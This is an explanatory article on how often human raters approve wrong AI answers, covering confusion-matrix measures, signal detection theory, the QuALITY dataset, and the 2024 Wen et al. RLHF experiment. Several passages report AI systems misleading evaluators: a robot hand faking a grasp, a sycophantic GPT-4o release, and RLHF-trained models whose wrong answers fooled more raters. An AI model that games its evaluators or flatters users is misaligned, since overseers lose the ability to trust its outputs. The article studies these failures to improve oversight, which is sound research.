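# Human evaluation error in question answering: how often raters approve wrong answers, and how the rate is measured

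## What it means for a rater to approve a wrong answer

Human evaluation error in question answering happens when people misjudge whether an AI system's answers are correct. A rater reads a question and the answer from a language model, a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of it. The rater then approves the answer as correct or rejects it as wrong. Raters reject some right answers and approve some wrong ones. Approving a wrong answer is usually the worse mistake, because people seldom recheck an approved answer.

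Measuring either mistake requires an answer key, a set of labels that the experimenter treats as the truth. Experimenters pick questions whose answers they know, keep the key from the raters, and use the results to estimate how well people would judge answers to questions that have no key. The key is often based on human judgment too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the usual source as experts working without a time limit, often several of them together, which costs too much to repeat for every answer a model gives. If the key is wrong about an answer, a rater who judges that answer correctly is counted as wrong.

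### Why people judge AI answers

One reason to collect human ratings is to compare models. On Arena, a public platform described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), users see answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. Companies run similar tests on their own customers. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that before a release it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and at which answers they prefer in side-by-side comparisons.

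The other reason is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human judgments, most often choices between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much people would like a piece of text. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and too costly to score every answer during training. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, developers also train the model directly on the outcome of the check.

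Both uses assume that answers that look right to people are right. This assumption failed in an early robotics case in 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it. The engineers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the general lesson that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behavior looks like.

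Often no such cue can be added to a written answer. Earlier research cited by Wen and colleagues found that raters take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A long source text makes these mistakes easier to make. A wrong answer may be supported by a real quotation that the source retracts four pages later, and the rater will find the answer convincing until he or she reads that far. A reward model trained on such verdicts will have the same weaknesses, so the language model can raise its score by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

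In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably contributed to the problem, since OpenAI says such feedback can favor agreeable answers. Users who tried the version before release seemed to like it, so their feedback did not reveal the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

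Flattery is a different fault from factual error. Raters can also prefer an answer without judging it correct. Lambert points out that the answer people choose from a pair is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Measuring how often people approve wrong answers therefore requires a simpler task, in which the rater says whether each answer is correct and the experimenter already knows which ones are.

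### Two hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 120 correctly and 80 incorrectly, according to the answer key. Raters who cannot see the key judge all 200 answers.

| | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

Every measure of rater error comes out of these four inner cells.

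| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | share of answers that are right according to the key | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| Approval rate | share of answers that raters judge correct | 138 / 200 = 69% |
| True-positive rate | among right answers, the share that raters approve | 102 / 120 = 85% |
| False-negative rate | among right answers, the share that raters reject | 18 / 120 = 15% |
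| False-positive rate | among wrong answers, the share that raters approve | 36 / 80 = 45% |
| Evaluation error rate | share of all judgments that contradict the key | (36 + 18) / 200 = 27% |
| Wrong share of approved answers | among approved answers, the share that are wrong | 36 / 138 = 26% |

The terms come from medical testing, and here a rater's approval counts as a positive test result. Medical writers call the true-positive rate "sensitivity" and the true-negative rate "specificity". Specificity here is the share of wrong answers that raters reject, which is 55%.

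Readers easily confuse the 45% with the 26% because both have the same numerator, the 36 approved wrong answers. The false-positive rate of 45% is their share of all the wrong answers, which a developer can use to see how many of the model's mistakes get past the raters. The 26% is their share of all the approved answers, so a user can use it to judge how far to trust an answer that a rater has passed. The 26% depends heavily on how often the model is right. If the same raters, still approving 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, judged a model that was right 90% of the time, fewer than 6% of the approved answers would be wrong, though the raters would be no better at catching mistakes.

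The evaluation error rate has the same weakness. For the 90% model, it would fall from 27% to 18%. A rater who approved every answer without reading it would have an even lower error rate, 10%, despite a false-positive rate of 100%. *OSReward* (2026), a paper on AI models that act as judges, objects that a single accuracy figure doesn't show the direction in which a judge errs.

### Approval minus correctness

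When raters approve 69% of answers and only 60% are right, it is tempting to take the 9 points between them as the size of the raters' error. The algebra is short. Write c for correctness, so that 1 − c is the share of wrong answers. Approved answers are either right or wrong, which gives

approval = true-positive rate × c + false-positive rate × (1 − c).

Subtract c from both sides. Since the true-positive rate and the false-negative rate add up to 1, the c terms combine:

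approval − correctness = false-positive rate × share wrong − false-negative rate × share right.

In the example, the raters wrongly approved 36 of the 200 answers (45% × 40% = 18%) and wrongly rejected 18 (15% × 60% = 9%). The evaluation error rate is the sum of the two percentages, 27%. The gap is only the difference between them, 9 points, because the wrong rejections offset half of the wrong approvals.

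They can cancel out entirely. In the next table, the raters' figures stay at 85% and 45%, and only the model's accuracy changes.

| Correctness | Approval rate | Gap | Evaluation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | +27 points | 36% |
| 60% | 69% | +9 points | 27% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 22.5% |
| 90% | 81% | −9 points | 18% |

When 75% of the answers are correct, the raters' approval rate is also 75%, even though they misjudge more than one answer in five. Out of 400 answers, they would approve 45 of the 100 wrong answers and reject 45 of the 300 right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this crossing point for AI judges, and the same arithmetic applies to people. The approval rate matches the share of correct answers when that share equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative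 rates. The approval rate overstates the model's accuracy below that point and understates it above.

The model accuracy at which a judge's approval rate equals the true accuracy depends only on the ratio of the judge's two error rates. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its approval rate is accurate when the model is right 75% of the time, and the same is true of the judge with error rates of 45% and 15%, because the ratio is the same. Both judges would approve 75% of that model's answers, but the second would approve one and a half times as many wrong answers as the first.

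The gap between approval and correctness can also widen because the raters have improved. If the raters in the 200-answer example approved 114 of the 120 right answers instead of 102, and still approved 36 of the 80 wrong ones, approval would rise to 75% and the gap would grow from 9 points to 15. The evaluation error rate would fall from 27% to 21%. The raters would be fooled as often as before and make fewer mistakes overall, but someone who saw only the approval rate and the correctness would conclude that they were being fooled more often.

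This matters most when people use approval rates to choose between two models. If raters approve 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones for both models, the model that is right more often will also get more approval, but ten more points of correctness will add only four points of approval. The ranking can reverse if one model's wrong answers are more convincing. The model in the example is right 60% of the time and gets 69% approval. A second model that is right only 55% of the time gets 76% approval if raters approve 65% of its wrong answers and still approve 85% of its right ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same reversal when researchers correct several models' scores using a single set of judge error rates.

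To show how often raters approve wrong answers, an experimenter has to report the false-positive rate itself. Comparing this rate between two models requires care because the models get different questions wrong, and some wrong answers are easier to spot than others. Some researchers therefore compute it only on the shared error subset, the questions that both models miss. Experimenters can also use the equation for approval to estimate how many answers are correct, if they know the rates at which raters approve right and wrong answers.

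### Poor discrimination and leniency

A false-positive rate of 45% could mean that raters can't tell wrong answers from right ones, or that they can tell them apart fairly well but tend to approve answers when in doubt. Psychologists' standard tool for separating these explanations is signal detection theory.

In the theory, each answer gives the rater an impression of correctness, and the rater approves the answer if that impression passes a threshold. Right answers give stronger impressions on average, but some wrong answers give stronger impressions than some right ones, so any threshold leads to some mistakes. Lowering the threshold makes the rater approve more right answers and more wrong ones. To approve more right answers but fewer wrong ones, the rater needs impressions that differ more between right and wrong answers.

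The distance between the groups is called d′ ("d-prime"), and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate).

The function z converts a proportion p into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies left of the mean, so z(50%) is 0. z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

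The 200 answers show why a subtraction gives the distance. If impressions from wrong answers follow the standard normal curve, centered on 0, and raters approve 45% of those answers, then 45% of the curve lies above their threshold, which puts the threshold at 0.126. If impressions from right answers follow a curve of the same width, and raters approve 85% of those answers, then the center of that curve lies 1.036 above the threshold. The distance between the two centers, d′, is therefore 0.126 + 1.036 = 1.16. A d′ of 0 would mean that raters approve right and wrong answers equally often. On the theory's assumptions, raters with a d′ of 1.16 who saw one right and one wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 79% of the time.

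Raters who approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have a d′ of 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. A second group that approves 90% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.18, also about 1.1. The second group tells right from wrong just as well as the first, but it approves more wrong answers because its threshold for approval is lower. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 40 points to 33, which wrongly suggests that the second group discriminates less well. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this difference, like the percentage of correct judgments and like either rate alone, mixes discrimination with leniency. If the false-positive rate had risen to 57% while the true-positive rate stayed at 80%, d′ would have fallen to about 0.67, and the raters would have been worse at the task. A higher false-positive rate shows worse discrimination only when the true-positive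 rate hasn't risen enough to keep d′ the same, so a study needs to report both rates to support that claim.

The criterion c (unrelated to the c for correctness above) measures leniency. It is −½ × [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-positive rate)], which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. Negative values indicate leniency. The group with rates of 80% and 40% scores −0.29, and the group with 90% and 57% scores −0.73. Some papers, including *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), count catching an error as the "hit". That leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of the criterion, so it helps to check which definition each paper uses before comparing their figures.

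All this depends on the assumption that both groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths particularly doubtful. Researchers can test these assumptions with graded confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts. If the widths differ, d′ changes when the threshold does, although it was meant to stay the same. In small samples, raters may also approve every right answer or no wrong ones, which makes z infinite. The usual fix is to adjust the counts, for instance by adding half an approval and one answer to each group before dividing.

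The right remedy depends on whether raters are too lenient or unable to detect the errors. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their threshold changes, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had stopped seeing the faults. Similarly, warning raters that many AI answers are wrong might correct leniency, but it would do little for raters who cannot find the relevant paragraph. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the likelier obstacles for them in its account of people who monitor AI systems, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. However, an approved wrong answer does the same damage whichever the cause, so d′ helps to explain a false-positive rate but is no reason to excuse it.

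Leniency is also not always a fault. The best threshold depends on how many answers are wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a rater should divide the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones, and reject an answer only when the evidence is at least that many times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. For the 200 answers, that factor is 60/40, or 1.5. Raters with a d′ of 1.16 who followed the rule would approve 82% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones, so the raters in the example, at 85% and 45%, are close to the best that people of their ability can do. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 9, and the same raters would make the fewest mistakes by approving about 90% of its wrong answers. That policy makes sense only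 if approving a wrong answer is no more harmful than rejecting a right one.

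## QuALITY: building an answer key for long passages

A trustworthy answer key for long texts is expensive because somebody has to read the texts. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022) paid people to read English passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and published 6,737 multiple-choice questions about them. Several later experiments on raters took their questions from this dataset, so any flaws in it carry over to their results.

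Of the 381 passages, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of these are science fiction. The other 96 passages are nonfiction, mostly articles from the magazine *Slate*. Science fiction is useful here because readers can't answer questions about an invented world from general knowledge and have to find the answers in the text.

### Writers who read the whole passage

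Earlier researchers had found ways to collect questions about long texts without having the question writers read them in full. For NarrativeQA, which covers entire books and film scripts, people wrote the questions from summaries, and more than 60% were "who" or "what" questions. Pang and colleagues wanted harder questions, so they hired 22 freelance writers to write them after reading the full passages. Each candidate first wrote ten trial questions, which three of the researchers checked. Eleven of the 22 had taught English or literature at a high school or college.

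Two writers worked on each passage, and each wrote ten questions. Each question had four options, only one of them correct. This format makes grading simple. With open-ended questions, a correct answer may be missing from the key, a problem that *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes in several older reading tests.

A writer earned $12.50 per passage, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions. Most careful readers had to choose the writer's answer, most had to find the question clear, and most hurried readers had to get it wrong. On average, 4.2 of the ten questions earned the bonus. The last condition gave writers a reason to make the wrong options tempting, so a model that picks a wrong option has picked one that a skilled writer designed to look right. After each round, the researchers also told writers which wrong options had tempted readers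 most.

### Careful readers and the majority label

To check the questions, Pang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Their qualification test had ten questions on a passage of about 3,000 words, and two of the questions were deliberately ambiguous. Of the 148 people who took the test, 45 passed.

In the untimed validation, a worker read the whole passage and then answered all 20 questions about it. Three workers did this for each question in the training set, the part meant for training models, and five for each question in the development and test sets, which are for evaluation. After each answer, the worker also responded to three questions about quality:

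- Is the question answerable and unambiguous? A worker could say no because two or more options were equally correct, or because the question was unclear or had nothing to do with the passage.
- How much of the passage does a reader need to answer correctly? The choices were a sentence or two, a long paragraph or two, at least a third, and most or all of it.
- Which of the other options was the best "distractor", the one most likely to tempt someone who had not read closely?

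The correct answer, or gold label, is the option that won more than half the votes, with the original writer's answer counted as one vote. Pang and colleagues dropped any question without such a majority, and any that most validators called ambiguous or unanswerable. That removed 883 of the 7,620 questions, nearly 12%. In 274 cases the vote did not match the writer's answer.

Workers earned $6.50 per passage, plus 50 cents for each question on which their answer and their judgment of whether it was ambiguous both matched the majority. The researchers called this a bonus for correct answers, but it could only reward agreement because no answer key existed yet. A worker who noticed an unusual but correct reading could lose the bonus by choosing it.

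Pang and colleagues also removed eleven workers whose accuracy, measured against the same majority labels, fell below 75% in any round. They threw out all the answers those workers had given in that round, collected new ones and recalculated the labels. If a worker disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of a passage's questions, someone else redid all of that passage's questions. These rules catch careless workers, but they also remove some honest dissent, which makes agreement among the remaining workers look better.

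The process cost $9.10 per question, including the work on discarded questions, or about $61,000 for the dataset. The test-set labels remain secret, so researchers who need the answers often use the 2,086 questions of the development set, as *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) did.

### Hurried readers and the HARD subset

Careful reading shows whether a question has a clear answer. To test whether the question also requires careful reading, Pang and colleagues gave it to five more workers from the same pool, a step they call speed validation. Workers could first study the question and its options for as long as they liked, without the passage. They then pressed a button to see the passage for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for words. After the passage disappeared, they had five more seconds to choose an answer.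 Failing to choose one counted as a wrong answer.

If at most two of the five answered correctly, the question went into the HARD subset, which has 3,360 questions, 49.9% of the total. The rest are called EASY.

The hurried workers were trying to answer correctly. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer, and they got 83.8% right on control questions that the researchers had designed to be answerable in the time allowed. On the writers' questions they averaged only 48.2%. Their accuracy on these rose steadily from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because workers learned better ways to search, so a question labeled HARD early on might have been labeled EASY a few months later.

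Five readers are also too few to sort the questions reliably. If each hurried reader has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, it will end up in HARD nearly a third of the time. If all five can only guess among the four options, the question will end up in EASY about one time in ten.

### What a skimmer misses

One HARD question is about Guin's story *Volpla* (1956), in which a man secretly breeds small flying creatures in his home laboratory and plans to pass them off as visitors from space. The question is why the creatures' vocabulary was limited when he took a few of them out to a valley. In shortened form, the options are:

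- (a) They had not lived long enough to learn enough English.
- (b) They were meeting things they had not known in the laboratory.
- (c) They were not intelligent enough for a full language.
- (d) They were mixing up English with their own language.

A hurried reader who searches for "vocabulary" finds a scene in which the narrator plans a vocabulary modeled on Basic English, a simplified form of English. Both options that mention English then look plausible, especially (a), since the creatures grow up in about a month. A reader who continues learns that the narrator taught them an invented language, which counts against (a) and (d), and that they learned its eight hundred words easily, which counts against (c). In the valley, the creatures have to connect their words for trees, rocks and sky with the real things, and they have some difficulty with "sky". They had lived indoors until then,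 so the answer is (b).

The example also shows the limits of the HARD label, since a search for "valley" would have led the reader within a few lines of the decisive evidence. The premise is also imprecise, because Guin writes only that the creatures had a little trouble with one word, not that the vocabulary was limited. Option (b) is the best of the four, but a rater who saw it alone might reasonably hesitate to call it correct.

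In other questions the evidence is further apart. *SCROLLS* (2022), a collection of tests on long texts, reprints a QuALITY question about why an alien expert's frown is so horrible. A reader can easily find the sentence about the frown, which mentions that he showed all his teeth. The explanation, that his species has fifty-eight teeth and most of them are pointed, comes about 1,400 words earlier. A skimmer who finds only the frown could easily choose a wrong option, such as that the expert is about to discover what the hero is really up to.

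Always choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the passage doesn't help either. Pang and colleagues found that this method was right 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Reading time

*SCROLLS* gives the average length of a QuALITY item as 4,193 words, including the question and its options, so the passage is about 4,100 words. Brysbaert combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) and estimated that adults silently read English at 238 words per minute for nonfiction and 260 for fiction. At those speeds, an average passage takes 16 or 17 minutes to read.

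People can read faster if they give up some understanding. The other speeds in the table are older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, which Brysbaert reports.

| Way of reading | Words per minute | Time for 4,100 words | Share covered in 40 seconds | Share covered in 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying for a multiple-choice test | 200 | 21 minutes | 3% | 15% |
| Ordinary reading, nonfiction | 238 | 17 minutes | 4% | 17% |
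| Ordinary reading, fiction | 260 | 16 minutes | 4% | 19% |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 9 minutes | 7% | 33% |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 6 minutes | 11% | 48% |

The 450 figure is doubtful because Brysbaert finds no good evidence for separate reading speeds beyond the difference between reading and scanning. Pang and colleagues themselves put the average passage at 25 minutes in their slides, which would be a slow and careful reading.

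Wen and colleagues later limited their raters to three minutes, more than four times as long as the hurried workers had with the text. In that time, a rater can read less than a fifth of the passage at an ordinary pace, or scan less than half of it. The rater's judgment therefore depends on whether they look in the right place.

The careful validators did not spend much longer per question. They took 50 to 60 minutes for a passage with 20 questions, or about three minutes per question, but they read the passage once for all 20. A rater who gets three minutes and a new passage for every question can't reuse the reading this way. The number of questions per passage can therefore matter as much as the time limit.

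Slightly longer time limits may not help much. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had a time limit and used written arguments and links to parts of the text. When the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds, accuracy improved only very slightly, and they then tried 120 seconds for half of the questions.

Pang and colleagues chose the HARD questions because people in a hurry had failed on them. Raters given a few minutes each will therefore probably have a higher false-positive rate on these questions than on ordinary ones, so the rate can't serve as an estimate for people who judge AI answers in general. It can still show whether the same raters, with the same time, are fooled more often by one model than by another. The tasks also differ, because the hurried workers chose among four options on their own, whereas a rater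 usually judges one answer that comes with an argument, which may lead the rater to the right paragraph or away from it.

### How often careful readers match the key

Some errors on HARD questions would remain even without a time limit. To estimate human accuracy, Pang and colleagues gave each of 367 questions from 20 passages to three new readers, whose answers were not used to make the answer key. The readers' majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of all questions, 97.0% of EASY questions and 89.1% of HARD ones.

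The sample is small. The percentages correspond to 24 mismatches, 18 of them among about 165 HARD questions, so chance alone could move the HARD figure by about five points in either direction.

More importantly, 93.5% is the accuracy of three people voting, while most experiments on raters score individuals. If each of three readers is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 94% of the time. The same calculation puts individual accuracy on HARD questions at about 80%. But mistakes probably cluster on the same few questions, which would bring the individual figures closer to the group's. During the main data collection, individual validators agreed with the label 91.2% of the time, but this is a generous estimate of their accuracy because their votes helped decide the label.

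In late 2021, careful readers scored far higher than the best model Pang and colleagues tested, which got 55.4%. On their public leaderboard, last updated in September 2024, the top system had reached 83.1% overall and 77.3% on HARD questions. As models approach or pass the human score, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

### Where the majority label is weak

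Agreement among readers is about the best evidence there is for why a character lied or what tone an essay takes, because no outside authority can settle such questions. Voting also corrects some individual mistakes. If each reader is right 85% of the time and errs independently, going from three readers to five raises the majority's accuracy from 94% to 97%. By this reasoning, the development and test labels should be more reliable than the training labels.

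Voting does not help when a passage misleads most readers in the same way. In the check on 367 questions, the percentages don't show whether the new readers or the key were wrong in the 24 mismatches. If the new readers made the same mistake as the key, the question would have counted as a success.

Some questions also lack a single clear answer. Even among questions that passed validation, validators judged HARD questions ambiguous or unanswerable in 7.2% of individual verdicts, compared with 4.9% for EASY ones. Pang and colleagues classified 500 questions by hand and found that 28% required interpretation or a reading of symbolism and 33% required choosing the best description, with some overlap. The validators were looking for "the most correct" option. A rater who approves a reasonable second-best answer adds to the false-positive rate, even if he or she understood the passage.

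Some questions can be answered from the wording of the options, without the passage. One of the 2021 models, trained on the questions without the passages, got 43.3% right overall and 38.2% on HARD questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Raters may therefore reject some wrong answers because they sound wrong. People seem to benefit less from the wording than models do, at least with only two options. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw a HARD question with its right answer and its best distractor, and their initial confidence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

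Pang and colleagues also overstate how much of a passage their questions require. They conclude that the questions need reasoning over the full text, partly because models did worse than people even when given excerpts that a program had selected using the correct answer. But those models were weak at reading comprehension, and the validators' responses suggest otherwise. Validators judged that a reader needed at least a third of the passage in only 26.1% of responses on HARD questions, against 21.7% on EASY ones. In nearly a fifth of responses on HARD questions, they judged that a sentence or two was enough. They often disagreed about this, however. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.12 on how much of the passage was needed, compared with 0.71 on the answers. An, Gong and colleagues (2023) reused 202 of the questions in *L-Eval*, after correcting or deleting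 some with faulty labels, and found that extracting the right paragraphs was enough to solve most of the questions. For many HARD questions, then, the difficulty for a hurried rater is finding the relevant paragraph among thousands of words, and less often combining evidence from the whole story.

Researchers can reduce these problems by selecting questions from the dataset more strictly. Michael and colleagues kept only HARD questions that every untimed validator had answered correctly and that validators had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. This removes many doubtful labels, though 59% of their questions came from the training set, where usually only three untimed validators checked each question.

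## The 2024 RLHF experiment and its shared error subset

Wen and colleagues posted their experiment in 2024 and presented it at ICLR in 2025. They tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch, even when nobody intends it to. Most earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for instance by instructing them to deceive readers. Wen's team had people judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF, then checked their verdicts against an answer key. In one comparison on QuALITY questions, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it.

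### One model before and after training

The researchers cut each QuALITY question from four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. To create the initial model, they trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, to imitate 531 answers with arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate experiment. They then put the initial model through RLHF twice, with a different reward model each time.

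The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 human judgments of QuALITY answers and the arguments for them, collected without a time limit in an earlier debate experiment. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 choices that Arena users made between two chatbot answers. Developers commonly use this kind of data, so a rise in the false-positive rate with the general reward model would be harder to dismiss as a quirk of one reading test. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported major bugs in the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. These bugs bear on why raters approved more wrong answers, but not on how the researchers counted the approvals.

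The same team repeated the comparison on programming problems with a different model. Ten students served as raters, and each had ten minutes per program and could run it on test inputs. During RLHF, the model was rewarded for programs that passed the two simplest tests available for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

### What the raters did

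For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All had experience in reading and question answering, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. After each person practiced on ten arguments, the researchers dropped those with very low accuracy, especially those who always agreed with the model's argument, and kept 35.

In the experiment, each rater saw the question, both options, the model's choice and argument, and the full passage, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Raters didn't know whether an argument came from the initial model or a trained one. No rater saw the same question twice, so different people judged the two models' answers to each question.

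Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. A rater who used the full three minutes on every verdict would earn between $30 and $60 an hour, and about $45 by guessing.

Raters rated answers on a five-step scale. They could be 100% or 75% confident in either option, or mark "I'm not sure", which stood for 50%. The researchers counted an answer as approved only if the rater's confidence in it was above 50%, so "I'm not sure" counted as disapproval.

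This rule lowers the measured false-positive rate because it doesn't count unsure ratings as approvals. Suppose that, before training, raters approve 41 of 100 wrong answers, reject 39 and are unsure about 20. The measured rate is 41%, but it would be 51% if raters had to choose and split evenly on the unsure cases. The rule can also exaggerate a rise. If the same raters approved 65 of 100 wrong answers from the trained model and were unsure about only 5, the forced-choice rate would be 67.5%. The rise would then be 16.5 points instead of the measured 24, because part of the measured rise came from raters who were unsure before.

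Screening out raters who approve everything also lowers the measured rate, but it makes the rise after RLHF larger, because their rate is the same before and after. If all ten dropped raters had approved everything and had judged as many answers as the others, keeping them would have raised the rate before RLHF from 41% to 54% and the rate after it from 65% to 73%, reducing the rise from 24 points to 19. Ten practice items are also too few for a precise screen, since a rater who is right 60% of the time will get four or fewer right about one time in six.

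### Comparing mistakes on the same questions

A model's false-positive rate depends partly on which questions it gets wrong. Suppose raters approve 60% of wrong answers to hard questions and 20% of wrong answers to easy ones, whichever model wrote them. Model A misses 40 hard questions and 20 easy ones. Model B misses the same 40 hard questions and 5 easy ones that model A got right.

| | Hard questions missed | Easy questions missed | Wrong answers approved | False-positive rate |
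|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, all errors | 40 | 20 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 28 / 60 = 47% |
| Model B, all errors | 40 | 5 | 24 + 1 = 25 | 25 / 45 = 56% |
| Either model, shared errors | 40 | 0 | 24 | 24 / 40 = 60% |

Model B's false-positive rate is nine points higher than model A's, although its wrong answers are no more convincing. The rate is higher because model B makes fewer of the mistakes that raters catch easily. An ordinary improvement in accuracy can therefore raise the false-positive rate, and a developer who compared the raw rates might conclude that training had made the model deceptive.

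To avoid this, Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on the shared error subset, the questions that both the initial and trained models got wrong. In the example, both models have a rate of 60% on that subset, so the false difference disappears.

Having only two options also makes the comparison cleaner, because two models that both answer a question wrong must have chosen the same wrong option. With four options, they could choose different distractors, one of which might be much more tempting. Here, the question, passage and wrong choice are the same, but the arguments and raters differ. The researchers assigned problems to raters at random, so the difference in raters should add noise without favoring either model.

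The method counts only questions that both the trained model and the initial model missed, so it covers less than the raw rate does. In the example, it gives a rate higher than either model's raw rate. The 65.1% figure therefore applies only to those shared questions and does not estimate how many of the trained model's mistakes raters would approve in general.

The false-positive rate is also specific to the pair of models being compared. The initial model's rate is 41.0% in the comparison with the model trained on the task-specific reward and 46.7% in the comparison with the one trained on the general reward. The two trained models may not share the same errors with the initial model, which could explain the difference. With about 100 questions in each subset, chance alone could also produce a difference of this size.

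### How the researchers chose and weighted the questions

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions. The two models were both right or both wrong on 200 of these, balanced between right and wrong, which gave about 100 shared errors. The researchers included only 50 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong, because such questions add nothing to the shared error subset and a random sample would have contained many of them.

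The sample underrepresents questions on which the models differ. The researchers therefore weighted each sampled question in proportion to the number of questions it stands for when they estimated correctness, approval and the evaluation error rate for all questions. The false-positive rate needs no such correction, because the shared errors in the sample are a random selection from all the shared errors.

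Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, both models are right on 300, both are wrong on 300, and only one is right on the other 400. The table shows invented approval rates for one of the models.

| Questions | In all 1,000 | In the sample | Weight of each sampled question | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 300 | 100 | 3 | 70% |
| Both models wrong | 300 | 100 | 3 | 60% |
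| Models differ | 400 | 50 | 8 | 50% |

The unweighted approval rate in the sample is 155 out of 250, or 62%. The weighted rate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 59%, which is the best estimate for all 1,000 questions.

The correction reduces precision somewhat, because 50 questions now carry 40% of the total weight. The 250 weighted questions are about as informative as 200 questions from a simple random sample. The researchers mention in a footnote that they concentrated on a different set of questions earlier in the study and reweighted the results later.

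### The results

The table gives the main results of Wen and colleagues, with the rates before and after RLHF.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, shared errors | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in false-positive rate | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
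| Rise in approval rate | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons. People approved the trained models more often although they were hardly more accurate.

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the abstract by Wen and colleagues are in percentage points. In relative terms, the question-answering rate rose by 59%, from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the programming rate rose by 62%.

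The evaluation error rate for QuALITY was high even before RLHF. At 42.9%, it was only slightly below the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. After RLHF it rose to 58.5%, so raters who had three minutes with the passage and a persuasive argument were less accurate than if they had guessed at random.

### Were the raters only more lenient?

The true-positive rate is needed to tell whether raters became more lenient or worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues do not list it among their measures, but the other figures allow a rough estimate of how it changed.

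If correctness stays the same, the earlier formulas for the evaluation error rate and for approval minus correctness lead to two equations, in shares of all judgments:

change in error rate = change in wrong approvals + change in wrong rejections

change in approval rate = change in wrong approvals − change in wrong rejections

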